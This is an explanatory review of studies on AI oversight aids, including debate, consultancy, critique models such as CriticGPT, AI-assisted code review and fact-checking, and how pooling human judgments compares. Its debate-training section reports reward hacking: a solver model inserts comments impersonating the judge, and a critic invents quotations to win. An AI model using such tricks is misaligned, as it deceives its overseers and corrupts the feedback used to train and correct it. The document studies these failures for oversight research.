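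Debate beat consultancy on every task. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and they also compared debate with direct answering. When the debaters could see an article that the judge couldn't, debate beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest. Judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

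The results were less favorable on text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge and the debaters' only advantage was skill. Debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so it had little to gain from their arguments. The weakest may have been unable to follow the arguments. If so, debate helps only when the judge is less capable than the debaters but can still tell a good argument from a bad one.

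The study also ran the comparison critics prefer, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend instead of being assigned one at random, and debate lost its advantage in average accuracy. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it thinks is right. In open debate, one debater does this and the other opposes it. The AI picked the right answer on 84% of the text questions with no hidden article and 88% of those with one. With a hidden article, judges were more accurate under open consultancy than under open debate. Without one, the two were about equal for the strongest judge, and consultancy was better for the weaker ones.

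Open debate kept an advantage over open consultancy when the AI was wrong. Judges in open consultancy usually accepted the consultant's answer whether or not it was correct, while judges in open debate rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. This is a poor trade for a user who wants the best answer now if the AI is right 88% of the time. But it may be worthwhile for a developer who uses the verdicts to train the AI, because rewarding wrong answers teaches the AI to repeat them.

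Nearly all of these experiments guarantee that one of the two answers is right. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Elasky and Nakasako describe an experiment without that guarantee, in which GPT-5 debaters each wrote a solution to a coding problem and defended it before an AI judge. When both solutions were wrong, the judge reached the correct verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. A single unaided reviewer, or a pool of five, would not have this reason to assume that either solution was correct.

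AI judges can show how a protocol behaves across many tasks, but their results may not reliably predict how accurate human judges would be. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, people were more accurate than AI judges in every condition. The AI judges were overconfident, while people judging debates were underconfident. AI judges also favored longer arguments, and weaker AI judges often changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

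AI and human judges can be equally accurate without being interchangeable. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same debates as their human participants, and it was right 69.8% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. They gave the same verdict only 68% of the time, so GPT-4o mostly erred on different claims than the people did. Two judges with that accuracy and unrelated mistakes would agree about 58% of the time. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 study that also tested voting, suggests a further difference.

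### Training with debate

Most experiments so far have tested debate without training any model to debate, although its proposers meant it mainly as a way to train AI systems. The study that used double consultancy did train its debaters, but to make the judge more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether debate also makes the trained model better at its own task. The same Gemini model played both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticized her solutions. A weaker Gemini model, kept fixed during training, judged whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward went up when the judge accepted her answer, and Bob's went up when the judge rejected it. In the comparison condition, Alice trained with the same judge but without Bob.

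Alice soon learned to exploit the judge when she had no critic. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. For example, she inserted comments in her solutions that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training she did this almost every time. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice kept most of what she had learned.

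Alice's best accuracy also improved slightly, from 72.6% without debate to 74.7% with it. Training on the true answers, which serves as an approximate ceiling, reached 77.3%. Debate closed 2.1 points of that 4.7-point gap, which the study reports as 45%. The longer-lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment. Some of the delay in reward hacking may reflect slower learning, since the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. Slower learning would not by itself explain the higher peak.

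Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers imposed limits of 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem. Giving Alice a chance to reply made the judge more reliable again. The New York University group had been unable to find AI systems that could mislead people about code. Training of this kind might produce such systems, although a bluff that works on a weak AI judge might not work on a person.

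The results also depend on the setup. Kenton and colleagues report that a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the critic increasingly exploited the judge, even as solutions became more accurate. They also report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

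The training study pooled judgments in a limited way. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on every solution, both with and without the critic, Bob, and Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favor. Without Bob, Alice still learned to fool the judge despite the averaging. The verdicts all came from one model, so they probably shared most of their mistakes, like the single-model juries described earlier. The study did not test how much longer Alice would take to learn to fool a panel of eight people.

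## Critique models and chat assistants

A critic can write for a human judge, as Bob did for an AI judge. Tests of such critics usually ask people to find errors instead of choosing between two answers. If one reviewer in five spots a bug, the group has found it, even though a vote would have gone four to one the other way. One experiment with a chat assistant pooled the answers of people working without it, so it directly compares an aid with pooled unaided judgments.

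### Training a critic on planted bugs

To train a model to find bugs, developers need programs with known bugs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI obtained them for CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on ChatGPT's code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. For example, one function originally made a list of n separate lists, but the altered version repeated a single list n times, so editing one entry changed them all. Contractors then wrote an explanation of each bug as if they had just caught it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to run an existing AI critic on the altered program and check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

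The same contractor then compared four critiques of the program, three by AI models and one based on their own explanation, without knowing the source of each. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, complained about trivial ones or invented a problem. They also gave each critique an overall rating. OpenAI used these ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model predicted the rating of each new critique CriticGPT wrote.

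Longer critiques catch more bugs but contain more false alarms. To control the balance, OpenAI had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques of each program and picked one using the predicted rating plus a bonus for every extra comment. A larger bonus produces longer critiques.

### CriticGPT against single reviewers

The study compared CriticGPT with the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about fifty minutes on each review, and could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs. Training on bugs of the same kind gave it an advantage, but ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more than the contractors.

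McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to a contractor's in 63% of comparisons. A contractor had already caught all of these mistakes during ordinary work, so the test left out mistakes that people tend to miss, where a critic might help most.

The researchers say the contractors did poorly mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they sometimes did not know a particular Python library and some bugs were hard to find. Extra reviewers could easily make up for short reviews, since each would add comments, but they would make up for missing knowledge only if one of them had it.

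In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, and they improved on CriticGPT mainly by removing bugs it had invented. These teams caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone. Shortening CriticGPT's critiques also reduced invented bugs, but no length setting balanced real bugs caught against invented ones as well as the teams did.

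One result comes close to measuring the effect of a second unaided reviewer. McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless, most of them not about code, and had CriticGPT write a single critique of each, without choosing among 28 candidates. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in hand, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases. When a second contractor re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

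The two percentages cover different sets of answers, so they don't show that a critique is four times as useful as a second opinion. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% covers answers rated flawless, whether or not a critic would have objected to them. If the critic had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, both methods would have led to the same number of lowered ratings. Some people may also have lowered a rating because they believed a false criticism.

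Critiques didn't clearly help contractors judge solutions to hard competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs would pass a set of tests, and could not run the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that looked right, but gave the contractors only one critique of each program, from an early version of the critic. Pooling judgments would probably not have helped much either, because people struggled to tell which program was correct in the hardest pairs.

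### Pooling lists of flaws

In the competition task, a group could vote on which program was correct. When reviewers list bugs, a group can instead combine the lists and keep every bug anyone found. If each reviewer finds a share p of the bugs, independently of the others, k reviewers together find a share 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose each reviewer finds 40% of the bugs in a program and raises one false alarm. In the third column below, the average is still 40%, but half the bugs are easy and half are hard. Each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding any given easy bug and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one.

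| Reviewers | Bugs found, all equally hard | Bugs found, half easy and half hard | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| 2 | 64% | 55% | 2 |
| 3 | 78% | 62% | 3 |
| 5 | 92% | 70% | 5 |

Adding a reviewer helps less when reviewers tend to miss the same bugs, but it never reduces the share of bugs found. This is an advantage over voting, where adding people can make the result worse. If five reviewers kept only the bugs that at least three of them had found, they would keep 32% of the bugs in the second column, fewer than one person would find alone.

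Combining lists also adds up the reviewers' false alarms. The table assumes that no two reviewers raise the same false alarm, so a group could discard them all by keeping only the problems that at least two people report. Five reviewers would then find 66% of the equally hard bugs. The group could also have another person check the combined list, which would still take some work but should take less time than looking for bugs from scratch.

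False alarms matter even more if the reviewers must accept or reject the whole program. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of seeing a serious bug in a program that has none. If one objection is enough to reject a program, a group of five will reject 41% of the good programs.

Comparing an aid with a group of unaided reviewers requires counting both the bugs found and the false alarms. An aided reviewer who finds 75% of the bugs does far better than one unaided reviewer. The aided reviewer does slightly worse than three unaided reviewers together if all bugs are equally hard, but better than even five if half are easy and half are hard. McAleese and colleagues compared critiques from CriticGPT and from human-CriticGPT teams with those of single contractors, so they did not compare either with a group of unaided reviewers.

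Extra reviewers would be expensive, though. At $20 an hour, five fifty-minute reviews cost about $83, while running an existing critic once presumably costs very little. An equal-budget test might therefore compare one aided contractor with only one unaided contractor, as OpenAI did. A larger group would still be worth testing for programs where a missed bug could cost far more than $83.

### An earlier test on summaries

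OpenAI had tested critiques as an aid two years earlier, on summaries instead of code. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to imitate human-written critiques. They then asked paid labelers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of particular aspects of a text, such as the setting of a story. Some labelers worked alone, and others could see up to eight critiques by the model. The labelers with critiques found about 50% more flaws.

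People can report flaws that aren't real, so the researchers also used summaries in which a labeler had deliberately planted a hard-to-detect flaw. Unaided labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time and aided labelers found it 45% of the time (±5 percentage points each). The people who had planted the flaws judged 73% of the unaided critiques and 71% of the aided ones valid.

Only one labeler worked on each summary in each condition, so the study didn't measure what several would find together. But if two unaided labelers missed planted flaws independently (73% each), together they would find 1 − 0.73², or 47%, of them, about the same as one aided labeler. Based on the reported averages, they would also write a similar number of invalid critiques, about 0.46 per summary (0.23 each) compared with about 0.39 for one aided labeler.

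The critiques therefore helped about as much as adding one unaided labeler, or somewhat more if labelers tended to miss the same flaws. Aided labelers took only slightly longer than unaided ones, so two unaided labelers would have cost nearly twice as much in wages as one aided labeler, which made the aid the better choice at equal labor cost.

The aid also drew on many people's judgments, because the model had learned from critiques written by the same pool of labelers. Saunders and colleagues found that the model's critiques were still helpful less often than people's, so showing a reviewer another person's list of flaws might have helped even more than showing them the model's.

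### Code review with an AI's draft

Software companies ask developers to review each other's code, and some now give the reviewer an AI's comments first. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The researchers planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to errors in logic, in 12 small programs. Developers reviewed some programs from scratch and others starting from a review by GPT-4.

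The median review found 50% of the planted problems with or without the AI. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes without the AI and 56 minutes with it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who started from the AI's review reported more problems overall, but most of the additional ones were minor.

GPT-4's reviews had already identified 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who received them added little. A developer who found half of the problems alone and then combined their list with GPT-4's would have covered about 71%, assuming the two missed problems independently. Instead, the developers concentrated on the parts of the program that GPT-4 had commented on. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an AI's review only after the person has finished their own.

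The experiment had an average of at least two unaided reviewers per program, and their comments varied more than those of the aided reviewers. In one program, three unaided developers reported eight problems in places where neither of the other two had commented, while three developers who started from GPT-4's review reported three. Across all the programs, unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines of code and aided reviewers on 371.

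This kind of variety makes combining lists useful. But a comment on a new line isn't necessarily a real bug, and Tufano and colleagues report the share of planted problems found for individual reviews but not for combined ones. If two unaided developers each independently found half the problems, they would find 75% between them.

In a third condition, the researchers gave developers a complete list of the planted problems and told them that an AI had written it. The developers kept nearly everything on the list, but took about as long as those with GPT-4's actual review. GPT-4 is well behind current models, so its 42% is out of date, but a stronger critic will not necessarily save reviewers time.

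More recent studies of AI in code review have mostly looked at other questions. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight expert developers assessed AI-written reviews of ten pieces of code and found some helpful and others irrelevant or wrong. The survey doesn't show what problems they would have found in the code on their own. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, tested two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Developers generally preferred seeing the AI's review at the start to asking for help when they wanted it, although this depended on how well they knew the code. The study by Tufano and colleagues suggests that seeing the AI's review first may not be the best way to find bugs.

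*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) had several people review the same code without an AI critic. The researchers planted faults in the code and, for some participants, labelled certain parts as written by an AI tool. The data could help show how many faults a group finds, but the researchers designed the experiment to measure the effect of the label.

### Chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues gave people a knowledgeable but error-prone chat assistant for two tasks. One used MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. The other used questions about the QuALITY stories, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story. Participants could question the assistant however they liked and restart the conversation to see whether its answers stayed the same.

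Four people answered every question in each condition, and the researchers also pooled their answers. For each option, they multiplied the four probabilities it had received, then chose the option with the highest product. A person who was only guessing therefore had no influence on the result.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| One unaided person | 57.2% | 48.6% |
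| Four unaided people, pooled | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One aided person | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four aided people, pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |

One person with the assistant did better than the pooled judgments of four people without it, by 9 points on MMLU and 27 on QuALITY. The aided and unaided conditions used different samples of 100 questions, so easier questions in the aided sample could explain the MMLU gap, but they are unlikely to explain one as large as the QuALITY gap.

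The assistant also reduced the benefit of pooling on MMLU but increased it on QuALITY. On MMLU, pooling raised accuracy by about nine points without the assistant but less than three with it, perhaps because people had accepted the same false claims. On QuALITY, pooling added only one point without the assistant and nine with it. Participants there often asked for quotations and searched the story for words the model mentioned, so they may have checked different passages and made different mistakes.

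The unaided pools could have been stronger. Each task originally had a fifth participant. Without help, the one on MMLU scored 84% and the one on QuALITY scored 89%, both higher than the four aided participants scored together. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because they wanted participants who lacked the skills or knowledge for the task, and because they could not completely rule out cheating. That makes sense for studying how people might supervise an AI that knows more than they do, but a company choosing reviewers would want to keep people like them.

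On QuALITY, giving one person more time may also work better than adding people. Four people with five minutes each use 20 minutes in total, which could be enough for one person to read a story, since that takes 15 to 30 minutes. In published estimates, people with no time limit answer 93.5% of the questions correctly. One person with 20 minutes might therefore have done much better than the pool's 50%, and possibly better than the aided participants.

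### Knowing when to defer

Bowman and colleagues suggested that people had done well by cross-examining the model. But in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reexamined the conversations and found that participants sent more messages on MMLU questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). Accuracy was highest when they didn't talk to the model. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY.

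Their explanation is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. A person with an assistant could then do better than either alone without ever spotting a false argument.

The scores on MMLU fit this explanation well. If unaided people know some answers and guess among the four options on the rest, they must know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2%. The model was also right 57.2% of the time when asked directly. If people took its answer on every question they didn't know, they would score 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that aided participants scored.

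The close match is partly luck, because people don't know exactly which of their answers are right and the model may find the same questions hard. Difficult questions could also explain the link between long conversations and wrong answers by causing both. But the calculation shows that cross-examination isn't needed to explain the result. If people mainly contributed facts that the model lacked, their contribution will shrink as models learn more.

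Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people would know few of the answers. They recruited 192 participants online and gave each person four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, talked to GPT-3.5, and answered again. They were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly, so participants would have done better by always accepting its direct answers.

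Half of the participants first read the model's argument for each of the two answers, similar to a debate without replies. They ended at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the analysis showed no clear overall benefit from the arguments. The arguments did help on questions the model had answered wrongly. The researchers had not planned the analysis behind this finding, but the result resembles the advantage that open debate had over open consultancy with AI judges.

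A vote among unaided people would not have done well here. If each had a 55% chance of being right and made mistakes independently, a majority vote of five would be right only 59% of the time. The unaided people weren't allowed to look anything up, so most had no information for a vote to combine.

### Research after seeing the AI's answer

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let people use the web. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of research for each. Everyone first saw an answer from GPT-4 and knew that such answers were right most of the time. Half also received a list of GPT-4's questions that they could investigate to check its answer.

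The list made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the work, quotes participants who took the lack of contradicting evidence as a sign that the AI was right. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions on its lists would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

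A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. The group was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but the result suggests that seeing GPT-4's answer added almost nothing to what one person could find on the web.

The ten people's scores also varied much more than those of the participants who saw GPT-4's answers. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the two main groups. If everyone had copied GPT-4, they would all have scored 75%, so the narrow spread suggests that participants in the main study often made GPT-4's mistakes. A vote among them would have kept most of those mistakes.

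Recchia and colleagues report only individual accuracy for the ten unaided people, although all ten answered the same 48 questions, so a majority vote would be easy to calculate. If people who are right 73% of the time made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 82% of the time with three people and 87% with five. The real figures are probably lower, because some questions were much harder than others. Three people would also need a total of an hour of research per question, instead of 20 minutes for one person. But one person with GPT-4's answer did no better than one person without it, so even a small gain from voting would make the unaided group more accurate than one aided person.

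## Two studies that measured both aid and pooling

Besides Bowman and colleagues, two teams have measured both an oversight aid and a vote among unaided people. Jain and colleagues collected several unaided ratings of every sentence in their fact-checking study. One person with the best version of the aid slightly outscored the unaided vote at first, but not after reviewers had practised. Carro, Mester and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared votes among the same people before and after a debate. One person who had read a debate scored about 15 points higher than an unaided vote, on questions that the vote had little chance of getting right.

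### Fact-checking by majority vote

The fact-checking study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the answer key, so the key includes any mistakes that most of them shared. The reviewers being tested came from an online pool and had no special skill in fact-checking. In the first wave, they worked without AI, and each sentence received 5.3 ratings on average.

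Single reviewers were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6% and the AI alone 87.7%. If the reviewers had made independent mistakes, a majority vote of three would have been right 84.5% of the time and a vote of five about 90%. The actual vote was less accurate than either, so the reviewers must have made many of the same mistakes.

The study's appendix gives the accuracy of the same vote as 84.7%, without explaining the difference. The two analyses may have handled ties differently, since the main one counted every tie as "inaccurate". Voting produced a little over a third of the gain it would have produced if mistakes had been independent, based on the lower figure, or about two-thirds based on the higher one.

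Both figures are below the accuracy of the AI alone, so a developer with this AI would have no reason to pay five people to check every sentence. People were more useful on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Jain and colleagues measured the AI's confidence by running it many times on each sentence and counting how often it gave its most common verdict. For 280 sentences, it gave that verdict in 62% of runs or fewer. The AI was correct on 60.5% of these sentences, and the unaided reviewers' majority vote was correct on 71.3%.

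The study doesn't explicitly label the 71.3% as a majority-vote score, but its other figures confirm that it is one. The AI was right about roughly 1,513 of the other 1,638 sentences. Adding 71.3% of the 280 sentences gives 89.3% correct on the full set, the score the study reports for a hybrid of the AI's verdicts and human majority votes.

The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it gave one of the best hybrid scores, and they did not test it on new sentences. This probably makes the unaided vote look slightly better on the 280 sentences than it would on similar ones.

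### One reviewer with evidence

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues compared unaided reviewers with reviewers who saw one of nine versions of the AI's output. The versions ranged from a list of search results to a full report with quotations, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. On the 280 sentences, single unaided reviewers were right 67.3% of the time. Only one version significantly improved on this. It showed search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict, and reviewers who saw it were right 73.3% of the time.

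One reviewer with this evidence was therefore two percentage points more accurate than the unaided majority in the first wave. That is only about six sentences out of 280, which could easily be chance. But the evidence slowed reviewers by much less than a factor of five, so one aided reviewer would take less paid time than five unaided ones. On these figures, the aid is the better choice for a manager deciding between the two.

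The evidence improved reviewers' accuracy overall because it helped when the AI's verdict was right and did not reduce accuracy when the verdict was wrong. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, reviewers were right 79.3% of the time with evidence and 71.3% without it. On sentences the AI had misjudged, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict had larger effects, both good and bad. Reviewers correctly judged 84% to 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, but they did significantly worse than unaided reviewers on those it had misjudged. The AI was wrong about two-fifths of the 280 sentences, so over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Showing the verdict might work better on sentences where the AI is usually right, but a developer could also accept the AI's verdict on those without human review.

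In one of the nine versions, a simple debate, reviewers saw one full report with the case for the sentence being accurate and another with the case against. They were right 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from unaided reviewers (67.3%) but significantly worse than reviewers who saw only the evidence (73.3%). They also did not differ significantly from unaided reviewers on either the sentences the AI had judged correctly or those it had misjudged, so they may have ignored the reports.

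This was a weak test of debate. The AI had no training in arguing for both sides, neither side could reply to the other, and reviewers had twice as much text to read as in the next longest version. Still, the result matches the reading experiments in which quotations helped judges and arguments gave no further benefit.

Jain and colleagues also offered some reviewers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided reviewers scored 68.9% with the offer and 67.3% without it, which is not a significant improvement. Reviewers with evidence scored 72.4% with the offer, but their lead over unaided reviewers with the same offer was no longer significant.

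The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a useful vote, so the researchers repeated the evidence condition with more reviewers. On the 280 sentences, single reviewers were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote 84.5%. Combining this vote with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 89.3% for the hybrid that used unaided votes. The aided vote was 13 points more accurate than the unaided one on the 280 sentences, so the evidence appeared to improve accuracy a great deal even after pooling.

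### Reviewers who had practised

But the aided and unaided votes came from different waves, and reviewers improved with practice. The researchers had opened the repeat to everyone who had taken part before. They then ran a last wave in which some reviewers worked without aid and others saw one of three versions of the AI's output. Single unaided reviewers in this wave were right 74.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave. This gain of almost seven points was slightly larger than the gain from showing evidence to less experienced reviewers.

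Some of the improvement may have come from a change in who took part, since people who are good at a task may be more likely to return to it. Some reviewers had also practised on fact-checking tasks for other teams. On the full set, unaided reviewers in the last wave scored 82.7% individually and 85.8% by majority vote, which is close to the AI's 87.7%.

The last wave is the fairest test because the aided and unaided groups worked under the same conditions. Jain and colleagues report its votes only as part of hybrids, but the hybrids' scores are enough to calculate the votes' accuracy on the 280 sentences. The hybrid with unaided votes judged 90.3% of all the sentences correctly, or roughly 1,732. Subtracting the 1,513 that the AI judged correctly leaves 219 of the 280, or 78%. The table gives all the results for the 280 sentences and marks figures calculated this way with "about".

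| Wave | What reviewers saw | One reviewer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No aid | Not reported | 71.3% |
| Second | No aid | 67.3% | Too few ratings |
| Second | Evidence | 73.3% | Too few ratings |
| Repeat | Evidence | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Last | No aid | 74.1% | About 78% |
| Last | Evidence | About 76% | About 80% |
| Last | Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 70.0% | About 69% |

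In the last wave, the unaided vote was about two points more accurate than one reviewer with evidence, reversing the earlier result. Evidence raised the vote's accuracy by only about two points, compared with 13 earlier. Both differences reflect only a handful of sentences, so the last wave gives no good reason to prefer one reviewer with evidence to several without it on accuracy alone. One reviewer with evidence is probably still cheaper, although the unaided vote also cost less than in the first wave because this wave averaged only 3.6 ratings per sentence.

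Votes with evidence reached 84.5% in the repeat but only about 80% in the last wave, although single reviewers did about equally well in both. The reason isn't clear, but the researchers limited the ratings per sentence in the last wave to give every condition the same number, which may have weakened the votes.

Showing reviewers the full report, with its verdict and confidence score, made them significantly less accurate individually than unaided reviewers, and made their combined vote about nine points less accurate than the unaided vote. Voting improved accuracy by about four points among unaided reviewers and among those with evidence, but not at all among those who saw the full report. One would expect this if the AI's verdicts led many reviewers to make the same mistakes.

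A company with a stable team of reviewers should give more weight to the last wave than to the earlier ones, because its reviewers will also gain experience. It would have a better AI too, since the researchers built their assistant on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is far behind current models. A newer assistant might find better evidence, but the AI alone would also get more sentences right and leave fewer for people to check.

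### Votes before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics, including quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. They recruited people online and asked each to choose between a true and a false statement. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because such flights weren't viable.

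Participants chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up. Among 92 people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant instead. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

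To measure voting, the researchers sorted 216 participants after the experiments into 72 groups of three whose members had read a debate on the same question. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time when based on participants' first answers and 62.5% of the time when based on their answers after the debate. Both sets of votes came from the same people, so this comparison avoids the problem of different waves in the fact-checking study.

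The first vote, a pooled unaided baseline, scored 43.1%, while a single person scored 57.6% after reading a debate. But that baseline is easy to beat, since tossing a coin would score 50%.

The vote did badly largely because of how the researchers set up the study. They wanted about half the participants to start with a false general belief, such as that nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. They chose topics unfamiliar enough to produce a roughly even split, and when one side was too large they removed some of its responses at random. They also wrote each false statement to fit the false belief. Before the debate, individual judges with a false belief chose the true statement only 20% of the time. A vote would usually go wrong in any group where such people were the majority, as they were in half of the groups.

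| General belief at the start | Vote of three, before the debate | One judge, after the debate | Vote of three, after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 66.7% | 70.2% | 83.3% |
| False | 19.4% | 44.4% | 41.7% |

The table sorts group votes by the majority's initial belief and single judges by their own. One person who had read a debate was 3.5 points more accurate than a vote of three people who hadn't when the initial belief was true, and 25 points more accurate when it was false. The comparison is approximate because each vote figure comes from only 36 groups, and many groups included someone who disagreed with the other two.

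Debate's advantage over an unaided vote therefore depends on how often most people start out wrong. In this study, that happened on half the questions. If it happened on a tenth of them, the figures in the table imply that the unaided vote would be right about 62% of the time and one judge with a debate about 68%, a gap of six points instead of 14 or 15. Debate's advantage on questions where most people are wrong is still important, because adding more voters can't help there.

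The ban on looking things up also weakened the unaided vote. In the debate about supersonic flights, an AI debater mentioned that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Anyone with a web browser could have found this in a minute. Each debate was at most 600 words long, which takes two or three minutes to read. A group of three people who each spent that time searching would be a much stronger baseline, and would resemble the unaided reviewers in the fact-checking study. They would do less well on questions that a quick search can't settle, which are the questions developers most need help with.

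### How much the voting added

The accuracy of votes rose 19.4 points with the debate, but 6.4 of those points came from voting itself. Among the 216 individuals, 19.9% switched from the false statement to the true one after the debate and 6.9% switched the other way, a net gain of 13.0 points.

Voting exaggerated the difference because it lowered accuracy before the debate and raised it afterwards. The 216 people came from a larger sample of 324, who were individually right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% afterwards. The vote was about five points less accurate than the average individual before the debate and about four points more accurate afterwards. These are rough estimates, because the people in the groups may have differed somewhat from the rest of the sample.

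A developer who already has a debate could therefore gain about four points by asking three people to judge it instead of one. This would triple the human time needed but require no more AI debates. Without the debate, adding two people would have made the verdict worse.

Carro and colleagues also tried giving more weight to confident voters. Weighted votes were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, the highest score of any method they tested with people. But the improvement over a simple post-debate vote came from two of the 72 groups.

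There is better evidence that a single judge's confidence indicates accuracy. In a combined sample of people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the cutoff to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just over a quarter of the judgments. A developer could save money by accepting confident verdicts and sending only the others to more reviewers. The study did not test this procedure, which would fail on questions where people are confidently wrong.

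Discussion didn't significantly improve accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 participants chatted online in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their individual accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion, but the discussion raised their average confidence from 66 to 71. In a separate experiment, 105 people each talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant.

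Navajas and colleagues found large gains from discussion, but only after averaging numerical answers across several groups. Carro and colleagues measured people's own choices between two statements after a single discussion.

### Panels of AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, so a developer might use a larger panel to make up for their mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They told each copy to start with either a true or a false general belief, to imitate the human groups. After a debate, panels of three voted correctly 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%. Neither the gain from the debate nor the difference between the two panel sizes was statistically significant.

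The votes mostly reproduced the beliefs the researchers had given the judges. Panels of three were right 95.5% of the time if most members had received the true belief and 12.1% if most had received the false one. With seven judges, the researchers again gave one side a majority of one, so the larger panels were no more likely to start with a majority that held the true belief. Panels whose members disagreed about different questions might have gained more from extra judges.

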